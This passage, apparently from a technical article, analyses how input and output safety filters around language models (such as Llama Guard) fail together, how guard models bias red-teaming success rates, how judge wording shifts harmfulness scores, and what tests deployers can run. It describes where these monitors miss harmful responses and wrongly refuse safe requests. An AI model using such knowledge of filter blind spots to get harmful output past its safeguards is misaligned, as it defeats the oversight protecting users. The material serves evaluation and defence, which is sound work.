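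The safe responses most at risk of being wrongly flagged are probably helpful answers that contain no refusal, and these are the responses output filters are supposed to let through.

### Two filters that miss the same cases

Many operators filter both prompts and responses, and the minimal standard in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls for "independent" input and output filters. The benefit of the second filter depends on how it performs on the cases that the first one missed:

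$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{input filter misses}) \times P(\text{output filter misses} \mid \text{input filter misses})$$

Suppose the input filter misses 20% of harmful exchanges and the output filter misses 10%. If their errors are unrelated, the output filter also misses 10% of the exchanges that get past the input filter, so 2% of harmful exchanges get past both. But if the input filter also misses every exchange that the output filter misses, the output filter misses half of those that get past the input filter. Then 10% get past both, the same share as with the output filter alone.

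Input-driven classification pushes a system towards the higher figure. An input filter lets a harmful exchange through when the prompt looks harmless. If the same prompt also lowers the output guard's score, the output filter is weakest on the exchanges that the input filter missed. The risk is greater if one guard does both jobs, because it can make the same error about the prompt twice.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, express the overlap as a correlation ρ between the two filters' misses. With miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂,

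$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In the example, the share that gets past both filters is 2% plus 12% times the correlation ρ, so a correlation of 0.25 raises it to 5%. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the safeguards they stacked around a language model were not independent.

Nobody appears to have reported this correlation for an input guard paired with an output guard, but Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains enough figures to estimate it. Meta measured how much Llama Guard 3 reduced safety violations by the largest Llama 3 model when used as an input filter, an output filter or both. The table shows the share of violations that remained. The column for independent filters multiplies the two single-filter figures.

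| Language | Input filter only | Output filter only | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24% | 25% | 6% | 14% |
| French | 62% | 55% | 34% | 41% |
| German | 43% | 40% | 17% | 23% |
| Hindi | 46% | 46% | 21% | 29% |
| Italian | 66% | 66% | 44% | 52% |
| Portuguese | 49% | 43% | 21% | 35% |
| Spanish | 59% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Thai | 57% | 61% | 35% | 49% |

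In every language, more violations got past both filters than would have if the filters' misses were independent. In English, more than twice as many did, which implies a correlation of about 0.43 between the misses. The second filter was still worth having, since the pair always did better than either filter alone.

The overlap doesn't prove that the prompt swayed the output verdicts. The same guard has the same gaps in what it counts as harmful whether it judges the prompt or the response, and some violations are hard for any filter to detect. On suicide and self-harm, for example, the input filter removed 62% of violations and the output filter 31%, but the two together removed only 62%.

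The false refusals (refusals of harmless requests) are more suggestive. In English they rose by 95% with the input filter, 25% with the output filter and 102% with both. If the two filters had blocked no requests in common, the rise with both would have been 120%. The 18-point difference comes from requests that both filters blocked, which make up about 72% of the output filter's added false refusals. In the other languages the share was between about 50% and 90%. This pattern would appear if the guard's verdict on the prompt carried over to the response, but also if the responses repeated the prompt's alarming words.

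These figures also rule out the possibility that Llama Guard 3 always gives a response the same verdict as its prompt, because the output filter would then have caused as many false refusals as the input filter. Another Meta paper, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), similarly found that 2% of borderline cybersecurity requests led to false refusals when Llama Guard filtered only the output, and 10% when it filtered both input and output.

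*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) directly measured how often two checks miss the same action, but for gates that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of 560 actions that a gate should stop. Both missed 5.2% of the actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% alone, but the rules and one of the judges both missed only 1.3%, about what would be expected if their errors were independent.

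Both of Yang's judges read the same text, so their errors can overlap even if neither confuses the prompt with the response. Texts that were hard for both judges explained between 32% and 62% of the overlap, depending on the method. The result still suggests that a second filter of a different kind adds more protection than a second language model. A filter's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much protection it adds. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by 20% but caught nothing that a stack of three judges had let through.

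None of Yang's tests involved an attacker who adapted to the gates. The research agenda *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) still lists as an open question whether the protection layers around AI agents fail independently enough.

### Guards as judges in research

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 39 used a safety classifier, most often Llama Guard, to judge the results. The prompts in these tests are usually all harmful, so a classifier that reacts to the prompt rather than the response will tend to count too many attacks as successful.

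If a fraction *h* of the responses is harmful, and the judge has recall *r* and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the safe responses, the reported rate is

$$\text{reported rate}=h\,r+(1-h)\,f$$

Suppose a judge flags every harmful response but also flags 20% of the safe ones. A model that gives harmful responses 1% of the time gets a reported rate of 20.8%, and a model that does so 10% of the time gets 28%. The ranking is right, but the second model's reported rate is only about a third higher than the first's, although its true rate is ten times as high.

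The inflation was smaller in the data from Wan and colleagues. Humans labeled 4.6% of the 1,040 responses harmful, while Llama Guard 3's verdicts imply a rate of 6.3%. Some of the extra cases reflect a different standard for harm. When a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, Llama Guard 3 flagged the story for violence, while two other judges treated it as parody. Empty promises of help can also inflate the rate, since the judges Yang and colleagues tested overrated how harmful such promises are.

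The judge's own instructions are another source of error. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) kept the responses fixed and varied only the instructions. Six models each answered 400 HarmBench requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only judge, then labelled every response under 12 sets of instructions with the same definition of harm. The sets differed in whether the judge was to assess each claim separately or the response as a whole, and in whether it was given an expert persona. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

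| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

The largest range was 24.2 points, for DeepSeek V3. Most of the variation came from wording alone. DeepSeek V3's results differed by up to 20.1 points across three versions of the same instructions. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but models in the middle often changed places.

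Copyright requests account for most of the effect. They make up a quarter of the test, and their harmful rate changed by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 for any other category. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which wording was most accurate. It also didn't change the users' prompts, so it measures a different weakness from input-driven classification, though both can affect the same research result.

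### Is extra caution after a suspicious prompt desirable?

An operator might want the output filter to be stricter after a suspicious prompt. Harmful responses are more common after malicious prompts, and it seems reasonable to block a borderline response when the person has just asked for a weapon.

But an input filter already supplies this caution, with a threshold the operator can see and adjust. If the output guard also counts a suspicious prompt against the response, the system uses the same evidence twice. This also adds no protection against harmful responses to harmless-looking prompts, which an input filter can't catch.

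This reply is weaker for operators who run only an output filter. But they may have left out the input filter because it blocks too many harmless requests, and an input-driven guard would bring back part of that problem. They could instead score the prompt separately and use that score openly, for instance to decide which responses need review.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested a system of this kind with Jev, a model that returns a probability for any yes-or-no question. The system blocked prompts with a harm score of at least 0.9 and passed those below 0.3 without further checks. For scores in between, Jev reviewed the response without seeing the prompt. The table compares this tiered system with a plain input filter on 720 harmful and 250 safe prompts.

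| System | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Input filter, threshold 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Input filter, threshold 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Tiered, original thresholds | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Tiered, retuned thresholds | 3.9% | 4.0% |

When both refused the same share of safe prompts, the retuned tiered system was only slightly better than the input filter. It was no better on prompts that Cognetti and Krishnamachari held back from the tuning. The comparison is somewhat unfair to output review, though, because it counts every answer to a harmful prompt as a failure, including the safe answers that an output filter should let through.

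Hiding the prompt from the reviewer also didn't prevent false alarms. Six of the 13 responses that Jev blocked were safe, including one on how to choke an opponent in judo. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool scored only the response and wrongly flagged 34 responses from Llama 3. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Since these filters didn't see the prompt, they were evidently reacting to alarming words in the response.

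### Checks a deployer can run

A deployer can test for prompt influence without retraining the guard. The tests should use the live system's template and threshold, since both affect the verdict.

The easiest check is the blank-response test, run with about 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts. A large gap between the averages for the two sets is a warning, but it doesn't predict how many real responses the filter will wrongly block.

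Matched pairs give a better estimate if the responses are safe after either prompt. The deployer should count the verdicts that change in each direction, not just the net rise. If none of 250 verdicts changes, the true rate of changed verdicts is probably below about 1.2%. Repeating the test with plainly harmful responses shows how many of them the guard lets through after a safe prompt.

A deployer can use label swaps to test whether the answer format affects verdicts. This involves swapping the option letters or, for a dedicated guard, the order of "safe" and "unsafe" in the instruction, and checking whether the verdicts stay the same. Zhang's results are a reason to try several wordings of the instruction as well.

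Finally, the deployer should split the error rates on ordinary labelled exchanges by whether the prompt and the response are each safe or harmful. Much higher error rates on the two mixed combinations, where only one of them is harmful, suggest that the guard is judging the prompt rather than the response. With 100 exchanges in each combination, an error rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Harmful responses to safe prompts are rare in ordinary traffic, so the deployer will probably have to write some. If the system also has an input filter, the deployer can run it on the same harmful exchanges to see how many get past both filters, which can't be calculated from their separate miss rates.
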